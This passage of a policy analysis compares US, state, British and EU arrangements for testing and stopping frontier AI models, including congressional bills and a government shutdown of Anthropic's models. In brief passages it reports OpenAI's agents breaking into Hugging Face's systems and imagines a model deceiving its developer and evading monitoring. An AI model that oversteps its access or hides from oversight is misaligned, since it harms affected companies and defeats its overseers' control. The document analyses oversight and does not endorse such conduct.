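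OpenAI's customers fared much better than Anthropic's. The delay to GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, and nobody lost a model they were already using. The delay gave intelligence agencies time to look for threats before the model was widely available. If GPT-5.6 was as dangerous as officials feared, a short, staged release was a sensible precaution. The public has no evidence to judge whether it was that dangerous, and no law required the government to provide any.

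### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary review framework in early August and presented it on August 4 to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The companies at the meeting agreed to take part, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House said it had no plans to publish the framework (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026), and it was still unpublished in mid-October.

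Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 review framework comes from news reports. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes how the government will handle models during the review. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that the framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but that officials were considering including them.

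| | What is known | What is not public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Models above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities, with open-weight models exempt as of August | The threshold and which models exceed it |
| Timing | Up to 30 days of government access before selected partners get the model | Any procedure for extensions or disputes |
| Security | Few employees have access, storage is highly secure, and logs record who uses the model | Which offices' staff get access |
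| Decisions | Various officials take part in the review | Who has the final word on a release |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose them together | Their names, the criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |

The exemption for open-weight models leaves a large gap. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Early government review would therefore be more useful for a dangerous open-weight model than for a closed one. But reviewing only American open-weight models would do nothing about Chinese ones that are free to download.

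The secrecy also goes further than the order requires. The order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold, and people in the field had expected to see the rest (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Smaller developers that weren't at the meeting can't easily plan for a review whose terms they don't know.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that research centers already working for the Pentagon, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The government could do both without revealing the benchmark.

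### Does the framework work as a license?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can have it. Several steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government shut down Anthropic's models, OpenAI then delayed its own model on request, and two weeks later OpenAI waited for approval before a full release.

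The administration replies that the order disclaims mandatory licensing. Officials say they restricted Anthropic reluctantly, after it refused to fix a specific problem. Sacks also denied that the restrictions were connected to the Pentagon dispute.

But the disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models. It doesn't limit what Commerce can do under export law, and the letter Commerce sent ten days later imposed a license requirement. The framework can be formally voluntary while the government keeps a separate way to punish a company for staying out.

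There is still little evidence for calling the framework a license. Both cases happened before officials had finished it, and no company is publicly known to have refused to join and then had a model blocked. The cases suggest that large developers now treat government approval as necessary, but they don't show that the government would block a model just because its developer declined a review.

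A developer that declines the review could still lose a great deal if it then received an export letter. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its letter arrived. The government can also refuse to buy from a company, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that if most developers join, customers and courts may gradually come to treat the review as ordinary care, and a company that stayed out could look negligent.

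Joining has risks too, because a developer has to show the government an unreleased product under terms that are not public. Joining also doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic worked with the government and Britain's testing institute on Fable's safeguards for weeks before the release, but it still received the export letter three days afterward.

Under an ordinary licensing law, an applicant usually knows the criteria, gets a written decision and has some way to appeal. The framework gives developers no public assurance of any of these. If it does work as a license, it probably protects them less than a formal one would.

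### When the testers could not act on their findings

CAISI had little influence over the decision to block Anthropic's models but more over the decision to restore them. The US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes before the heads of various agencies approved the release.

Anthropic gives a different account, saying that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the government had used as the reason for a worldwide shutdown. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a gap worth fixing. Outsiders cannot check these accounts without a published assessment from CAISI.

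Rasser argues that Congress has two separate problems to solve. The government has to improvise with laws meant for other purposes when its tester lacks legal authority, and an agency with authority may act on unverified claims when it has no credible tester. Both happened in June. He would match the response to the finding, so a narrow jailbreak might lead only to a patch and closer monitoring, while a shutdown would require an acute threat. Commerce instead went straight to the most drastic option about a day after Jassy's call with Bessent.

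A tester with the power to stop a model might not have done better. It might have been as slow to approve Fable as critics say the NRC is to approve reactors. Decisions with large economic and diplomatic effects arguably belong to elected officials, and acting within a day would have been right if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said. But officials could have first asked CAISI whether other models on the market could do the same things, a question the House members put to Lutnick six days after the shutdown.

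## Bills in Congress: Commerce, Energy or a new body

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several permanent arrangements for overseeing frontier AI, but none had become law. The proposals mostly address the same risks, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. They differ on which body should handle these risks and whether it should be able to stop a model's release.

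### Mandatory tests at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly the scale of the largest models, would have to take part. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused, or that released a model without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

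The bill would give the department more access to frontier models than any federal tester has ever had. But the department could not write safety rules and would have no express power to reject a model it has tested. Hawley and Blumenthal mainly wanted to give Congress data for a later decision. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including whether Congress should create a new agency. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

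Hawley said in September 2026 that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

### Two bills for the Commerce Department

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored two bills that would keep the work at Commerce. The smaller one, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law. The June 2026 committee version of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* would keep CAISI inside NIST, authorize $20 million a year, and let it pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns. It would also rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

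Testing would remain voluntary, and the bill rules out any regulatory or enforcement authority. CAISI's director could publish test results but would not have to. The most useful clause may be the one requiring the White House to include the director in its interagency meetings on AI policy, since the White House kept CAISI out of such meetings in May.

Under the bill, the Commerce secretary "may" also study whether CAISI should join another agency in the department or become a separate agency there. A secretary who didn't want to lose CAISI could skip the study, and the study wouldn't have to consider moving CAISI to the Energy Department.

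Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the much broader *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on July 23. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and license private "independent verification organizations". A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would have access to the company's systems and staff, and would report to the government at least every six months.

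The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines roughly as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Somewhat smaller developers would publish a safety plan and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it. This auditor would not need a license and would not have to judge whether the plan was good enough.

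Using private verifiers would let the government oversee the companies without hiring hundreds of testers itself, but the companies would choose and pay the people who check them. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules are meant to address this, and the under secretary could revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. But a verifier that depends on one or two huge clients may still hesitate to give them bad news.

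*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, notes that the Commerce secretary alone would choose the under secretary, while the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The bill does not mention CAISI, although an earlier draft gave much of the same work to CAISI's director. It also authorizes no money for the office beyond registration fees from developers, so the under secretary might have to borrow CAISI's staff to judge the verifiers.

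### Anthropic's draft

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing and to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models. The company later circulated a draft bill in Congress that would give the government much less power. Politico published the draft on October 16.

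Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes Anthropic's draft bill as weaker than the FRONTIER Act on the points that matter most. Outside evaluators would assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order could do to the developer, its users and the public, but according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

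Hashim also thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. He thinks the rest reflects Anthropic's experience of being targeted by a "capricious" government. He is probably right, but that experience also gave Anthropic a reasonable argument for involving a judge, because in June the government gave the company 90 minutes and never published its evidence. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the language on overriding state laws.

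### Proposals for a new agency

Before Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, they proposed a new agency in a September 2023 framework, a short outline for a bill. This independent oversight body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To get a license, companies would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The body could audit the companies, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, turned a similar idea into detailed model legislation.

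| Proposal | Who tests | Who sets safety rules | Who licenses evaluators | Who can stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | The Energy Department, with mandatory participation | Nobody yet, but Energy recommends rules to Congress | Nobody | Nobody, if the developer has complied with the program |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, if the developer agrees | Nobody, but CAISI supports voluntary standards | Nobody | Nobody |
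| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers, for the largest developers | The under secretary for AI security | The under secretary | The Commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Private evaluators that certify themselves | Commerce cannot define what counts as safe | Nobody | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework (2023) | Developers, with audits by the new body | The new body | Nobody, because it licenses developers instead | The new body, by withholding a license |

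Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would instead give authority to the Department of Homeland Security. Their bill would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the department order shutdowns, according to Roll Call. The department includes CISA, but after the staff cuts there, the department would need to rebuild its technical expertise before it could use this power well.

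### If a tester finds a biological-weapons capability

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday. On the Monday before, a tester discovers that it can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus, providing help that isn't available elsewhere.

Under the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would describe any danger its tests found in a formal report to the developer, and could recommend fixes. Even so, a developer that had supplied all the information the department requested could release the model soon afterward. Congress might not learn of this until the department's next annual update. Officials could perhaps delay the release by demanding more information, since the developer may not release the model until it complies. A court might not accept this if the department already had what it needed for its tests.

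H.R. 9363 would help only if the developer had volunteered the model for testing. CAISI's director could send the assessment directly to the National Security Council that day, but the bill would give nobody new power to act on it. One clause also bars any government from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gave CAISI, so the developer could argue that an export order based on the test is prohibited. But without this protection, companies might stop volunteering their models.

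The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed timetable. The verifier would have to tell the Commerce secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at the latest. The secretary could issue a provisional order at once, without a hearing if there was no time for one, and the order would bind the developer on delivery. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

But if the verifier found the problem on Wednesday, its deadline would fall on Saturday, the day after the release. The bill doesn't require the developer to wait. The secretary could still cut off access to a model on the company's own servers, but an order would come too late if the company had published the weights. The developer's lawyers could also argue that a capability isn't an "imminent" catastrophic risk until somebody tries to use it.

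A smaller developer would have no licensed verifier, so a dangerous capability might not be found by anyone outside the company before the model's release. The bill would give the developer 72 hours to report incidents involving harm, loss of control, theft of weights or deception by a model, but this requirement would not cover the discovery of a dangerous capability. If the developer tested for the capability, it would have to publish the results by the day it released the model.

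Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator might find the capability just as quickly, but Commerce would then have to prepare its own detailed case for a judge. Federal judges can act within a day in an emergency, but whether they would here depends partly on how well Commerce could explain the biology. Commerce might have few people able to do that by Friday.

The 2023 framework leaves open whether the new body would license each model separately or grant one license for all of a company's models. If one license covered them all, the body would have to suspend it in time to stop the release. Licensing each model is the safest arrangement in this example, because the developer would have to wait for approval before release. It would also delay every harmless model while the body worked through its applications.

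### Would the FRONTIER Act prevent another June?

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers also address several complaints about the shutdown of Anthropic's models. The secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and send a copy to Congress within three days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days, and to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The bill would also make these orders the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to get around this by giving another reason, such as a foreign customer's ties to China.

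Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still have little recourse to the courts in the first weeks of an order. A provisional order could last 45 days, during which a court could hear only constitutional objections. The secretary could then issue a renewable 90-day final order, which the developer could challenge. Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days, so a secretary could restrict a model for that long under a provisional order and let the order lapse before a judge could examine the evidence.

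Most of the system would also start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the first one with room for clients was licensed. The bill does not delay the secretary's emergency powers, so for perhaps a year and a half the secretary could stop a model with no licensed verifier to advise on it.

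### How committee referral favors Commerce

In the House, the Speaker sends each bill to the committee or committees whose jurisdiction covers it. The Senate usually sends each bill to one committee, based on the bill's main subject. Sponsors can therefore word a bill so that it goes to a committee likely to support it.

H.R. 9363 amends a 2020 law on AI research and gives the work to NIST. Both the law and NIST fall under the House science committee. Obernolte sits on that committee, which approved the bill on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee mostly handles research agencies and has little jurisdiction over business regulation. This and NIST's tradition of avoiding regulatory power may be among the reasons the bill gives CAISI none.

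The published text of the FRONTIER Act leaves the committee's name blank, but its contents point to the House energy and commerce committee. That committee would receive annual reports on the market for verifiers and, along with the Senate commerce committee and both judiciary committees, the secretary's emergency orders. It also handles interstate and foreign commerce, a phrase that appears throughout the bill, though the phrase would probably be there anyway because it ties the bill to Congress's constitutional power over commerce. The committee describes its jurisdiction as the broadest of any authorizing committee in Congress. It oversees much of the Energy Department, so it has less reason than most committees to care whether Commerce or Energy is put in charge of frontier AI.

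The Senate's division of oversight between committees probably hurt the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The bill went to the commerce committee, which oversees the Commerce Department, but the energy and natural resources committee oversees the Energy Department. Senators on the commerce committee were therefore being asked to create a program that other senators would probably supervise. Hawley doesn't sit on the commerce committee, and only one of its 28 members had cosponsored the bill, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page.

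This can't be the whole explanation, because most bills die in committee. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was working on another AI bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

### The case for Commerce

CAISI, which is part of Commerce, already tests models and works with most of the large developers. BIS, also in Commerce, has experience investigating companies and enforcing orders. A new law could connect CAISI to an office with the authority to act, without moving either to another department.

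Trahan said the FRONTIER Act would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", and keep it from being buried among the national security agencies. Her bill requires more publication than the current framework, including redacted versions of the verifiers' reports. But CAISI stopped publishing its own reports while it was at Commerce, so the openness would come more from the bill's requirements than from the choice of department.

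The obvious objection is that Commerce promotes American business. The FRONTIER Act would also leave the final decision to a political appointee, the secretary, who would have to consult the under secretary before issuing an emergency order but would not need the under secretary's agreement. The secretary could therefore order a shutdown that the experts opposed, or refuse one that they wanted because a major American company would lose money. The verifier could report the danger but could not require the secretary to act.

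### The case for Energy

The Energy Department has far more experts than CAISI. Its 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists and other researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill. The labs have some of the world's fastest computers, decades of experience with nuclear, chemical and biological threats, and the classified knowledge needed to tell whether a model has described a nuclear weapon correctly. The department's nuclear security agency has worked with Anthropic on this problem since 2024.

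AI testing could also benefit from a practice of the nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's weapons work, and each has an interest in finding the other's mistakes. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill provides for similar checks through independent outside assessments and tests in which the evaluators don't know which model they have.

But the Energy Department also promotes AI. The 2024 bill's main purpose was to promote AI in the department's own missions. In 2025 the department offered four of its sites for AI data centers and signed agreements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to use AI in scientific research. It would be testing its partners' products, a conflict similar to the one at its forerunner, the Atomic Energy Commission.

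Energy's conflict of interest would probably be milder. The department wants better tools for its scientists and doesn't need any particular company to succeed. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not give it the final decision on releases, so it would have fewer chances to favor a partner. This could change if Congress took the department's advice on a permanent system. Under the bill, Energy would advise on whether a new agency should take over some of this work, and it might not be neutral after spending a year building a testing program.

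Classified tests would also be hard for outsiders to check, as the NSA's are. The bill requires a report to the developer but not to the public.

### The case for a new body, and the objections

A new agency could have safety as its only mandate and hold all four oversight powers. It could hire specifically for this work, and its leaders wouldn't have to weigh a model's risks against exports, scientific research or spying. A commission with fixed terms and members from both parties might also resist a president who wanted to favor one company or punish another.

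The main practical objection to a new agency is the time it would take to set up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later with staff and powers from existing regulators. An AI agency would have to recruit from the small group of people who can test frontier models, and would probably start by hiring CAISI's staff. If it took a year to open, the models would have changed a great deal by then. Congress could limit the effect of the delay by leaving CAISI in place until the new agency was ready, but both would then need people to run them.

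The promised independence may also be weaker than it looks, since Trump has already removed members of the NRC and the NTSB.

Some critics object to licensing itself. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would have to approve speech before publication. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, mostly answered that this is what one would expect Cato to say, which doesn't settle whether the bill is constitutional. Some courts have treated computer code as speech, but the government also approves drugs and aircraft before anyone can sell them. A model that helps someone make a virus has something in common with both speech and those products.

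Duffield's objection could also apply to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. But those orders would require evidence about a particular model, while a permit system would restrict every model in a category until the agency approved it. Small developers might find the paperwork harder to afford than would the large companies the agency was mainly meant to restrain.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

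By the summer of 2026, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had been in the Senate commerce committee for about nine months with no recorded progress. The House science committee had approved H.R. 9363 in June, but that bill still needed votes in both chambers.

The FRONTIER Act began with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of them, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called AI risk a "four-alarm fire" in the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containment.

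In mid-September no AI safety bill had enough support to pass. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves, and Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Some Democrats and safety advocates also opposed the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws. Thune and Klobuchar had not yet released their bill, and Anthropic's draft had no sponsor in Congress when it leaked. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced and referred to committee again.

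## US states, Britain and the European Union: who oversees developers there

While Congress debated which federal agency should oversee frontier AI, California, New York and Illinois gave their own agencies part of the job. The European Union has a regulator that can fine any developer that sells in Europe, wherever it is based. Britain has a strong testing institute, but the institute has no legal powers.

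### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned over $500 million the year before. They must publish a safety framework and follow it.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) divides oversight among several offices. The Office of Emergency Services, which also responds to wildfires and earthquakes, receives reports of "critical safety incidents" and regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally. Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking the bill's rules. The Department of Technology advises the legislature on whether the law still covers the right companies.

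A fourth body, the Government Operations Agency, would plan a public computing cluster for AI research if the legislature pays for it. This keeps the main task of promoting AI separate from the safety reports, but probably by accident, since a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed would have put both the cluster and a new Board of Frontier Models in that agency.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, receives developers' reports, writes rules and charges the developers for its costs. A large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement about its owners and contacts. This resembles a license, but the office can't reject a filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous. It can fine an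 unregistered company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. Larger penalties require a lawsuit by the attorney general.

Under Illinois's SB 315, incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, only the attorney general can sue for the large penalties, and the money goes into a fund for the attorney general's projects. This gives the office a small financial reason to enforce the law.

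Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Before final passage, the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* barred either side from having a financial interest in the other and barred fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

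| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Financial Services office, within 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours |
| Who sues for the large penalties | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
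| Who can add reporting duties by regulation | Nobody | Financial Services office | Nobody |

None of these laws lets a state office test a model or stop its release. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the same wording from New York's law. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the break-in to California as a critical safety incident. It would have had to if the agents had deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

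### Why an emergency office, a bank regulator or an attorney general?

The public record best explains why these offices have so little power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions legislators made to the bill's opponents. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers and had the Department of Technology make recommendations instead.

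The reasons for choosing the Office of Emergency Services are less clear, but it may have helped that the office already runs a 24-hour center that takes reports of chemical spills and that it includes the state's cybersecurity center. The committee acknowledged that police and other authorities may be able to respond faster, so developers must report an imminent danger to life within 24 hours to a suitable authority, which need not be the emergency office.

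New York's original bill gave the attorney general access to developers' full safety plans. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version moved the reports to the Department of Financial Services to align with California. That accounts for taking the reports away from the attorney general, but not for giving them to a financial regulator, which California had not done.

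The department has some useful experience. It checks banks' defenses against hackers, bills companies for their own supervision, and has licensed crypto firms since 2015. It may also have wanted to know about models that threaten banks. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a top New York regulator told banks and insurers that a powerful new model can be a reason to update their risk assessments. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests another advantage, that states could exchange confidential AI reports through a platform financial regulators already use. But bank examiners have no special knowledge of biological weapons, and Alston & Bird, a law firm, describes the act as a significant expansion of the department's authority, since it now covers developers with no connection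 to finance.

Illinois seems mostly to have copied other states. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), gave an emergency agency, a technology department and a computing cluster called ILCompute the same roles as their counterparts in California. Two alternatives, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* and *HB4705*, would have sent incident reports to the attorney general. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, which relied on a local news service, the emergency agency, Anthropic and others had input on SB 315's amendments. The agency was perhaps a better choice than California's, because it also licenses radioactive materials and monitors nuclear plants.

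An attorney general has lawyers ready to sue and, in all three states, is elected separately from the governor, so a governor who wants to attract AI companies can't simply order the attorney general to drop a case. But companies may write less candid reports to an office that can also sue them. California and New York reduce this problem by having reports go to another office first, though that office can pass them on to the attorney general.

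### What an override would remove

Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules. The order can't cancel a state law, so it relies on lawsuits and the threat of withholding broadband money that Congress had approved, as Government Technology reported when New York's governor signed the RAISE Act.

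In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would override state AI laws for three years. Under the draft, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, large developers would instead have to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors licensed by CAISI, which would get $100 million a year. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Most Democrats thought the override was too broad, and Transformer reported that this had all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress. Its sponsors then put a different version of the federal system, again with an override, into the FRONTIER Act.

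The case for one national rule is fairly strong. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three state laws effectively reach every major frontier developer in the world, so legislators in New York or Illinois can set rules for people who can't vote for them. State governments also know less than the federal government about weapons and foreign spies. California and Illinois apply the same reasoning within their own borders by barring their cities from regulating frontier developers.

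But the laws still share most of their wording, so a company that complies with one has done much of the work of complying with the others. This could change if New York's office uses its power to add reporting requirements, or if many more states pass their own laws.

If Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing them, it could remove the only American laws that specifically require developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. A company might then have no legal duty to tell any American government that its model had deceived it and evaded its monitoring. The Super Intelligence Force and CAISI would still have to rely on companies to cooperate.

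The state laws offer a less risky way to reach a national standard. Each lets officials designate federal rules that developers can follow instead. In California and New York, this covers incident reporting. Illinois lets federal rules replace the whole act, but only if they also require audits at least as strict as its own. State duties would then apply until comparable federal duties replaced them.

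### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also supposed to help the economy grow and bring AI into public services. On the day of the renaming, the department announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using its models in government. The department was therefore working with a company whose models its institute tested, much as the Energy Department would be under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

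There is no public sign that this has softened the institute's findings. According to Transformer, the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which works out to close to $90 million and more than 90 people.

The institute can't demand access to a model, fine a developer or block a release. This was a problem at first. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading companies agreed to early testing, but the following April Politico reported that most still weren't letting the institute test models before release. By mid-2026 the institute was finding weaknesses in the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies get skilled testing at little cost and can refuse to continue, so they have little reason to stay away.

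The institute's influence inside the British government comes partly from personal connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became its interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Britain therefore has a conflict like the NSA's between exploiting software flaws and fixing them, but its main model testers work in a civilian department.

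Such influence can disappear with a change of prime minister. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but in mid-2026 the institute still had no regulatory powers. Even with those powers, Britain would find it hard to stop a dangerous American model from spreading, because it could mostly control only access within Britain.

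### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and has legal powers that the British institute lacks. Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The office can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $3 million per violation in New York.

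The EU's strictest duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, the EU regulator can also consider a model's capabilities and number of users, and a panel of scientists can alert it to dangerous models below the threshold. California has to pass a new law to change its definition.

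In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to expand the jurisdiction of its AI Office. The office, instead of national regulators, would supervise many AI products if the same company made both the product and the general-purpose model inside it. The proposal would also delay rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but keep the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

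The office has a full dual mandate, because it also promotes AI. It supports European startups and research, and helps carry out an October 2025 strategy that directs about €1 billion toward getting businesses and public services to use AI. Supporters can argue that officials who know how companies use the technology will write more practical rules. The conflict is also less direct than at the Atomic Energy Commission, since most of the leading developers the office supervises are American. The office might be tempted to be lenient with Mistral, the best-known French developer, or stricter with Mistral's foreign rivals. Trump's threats of tariffs over European digital rules put pressure on it to be lenient with American developers, and would do so even if it had no promotional role.

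With only a few months of enforcement by December 2026, it is too early to tell which of these pressures matters most.

### Experts without powers, powers without experts

New York is the clearest example of a government passing a law before hiring the people who have to apply it. Its AI office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The hire was previously a technology company's top lawyer. The attorney general did not announce a separate AI enforcement unit until November 17 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

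A small legal staff can tell whether a company has published its framework on time, but it will have more trouble judging whether the company's tests for dangerous capabilities are any good. New York plans to get help from a new research center at Binghamton University. The center is supposed to bring together more than 80 researchers, evaluate advanced models and help the office review companies' frameworks, according to the Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張子恆, 2026). But the law doesn't require developers to give the center their models, so the center may have to ask for access, as the British institute does.

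The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, by its own count, but many of them work on research funding, AI adoption and other policy. That year it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing models. Its right to demand access to models will be most useful if it can hire people who know what to look for, but it competes for them with companies that pay far more.

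The British institute's experience suggests that a tester with expertise can achieve a lot with companies that want its help. It is much weaker evidence that expertise can influence a company that has decided to release a model anyway. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically hold back a model that failed an independent safety test.

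## What decides which agency gets the authority

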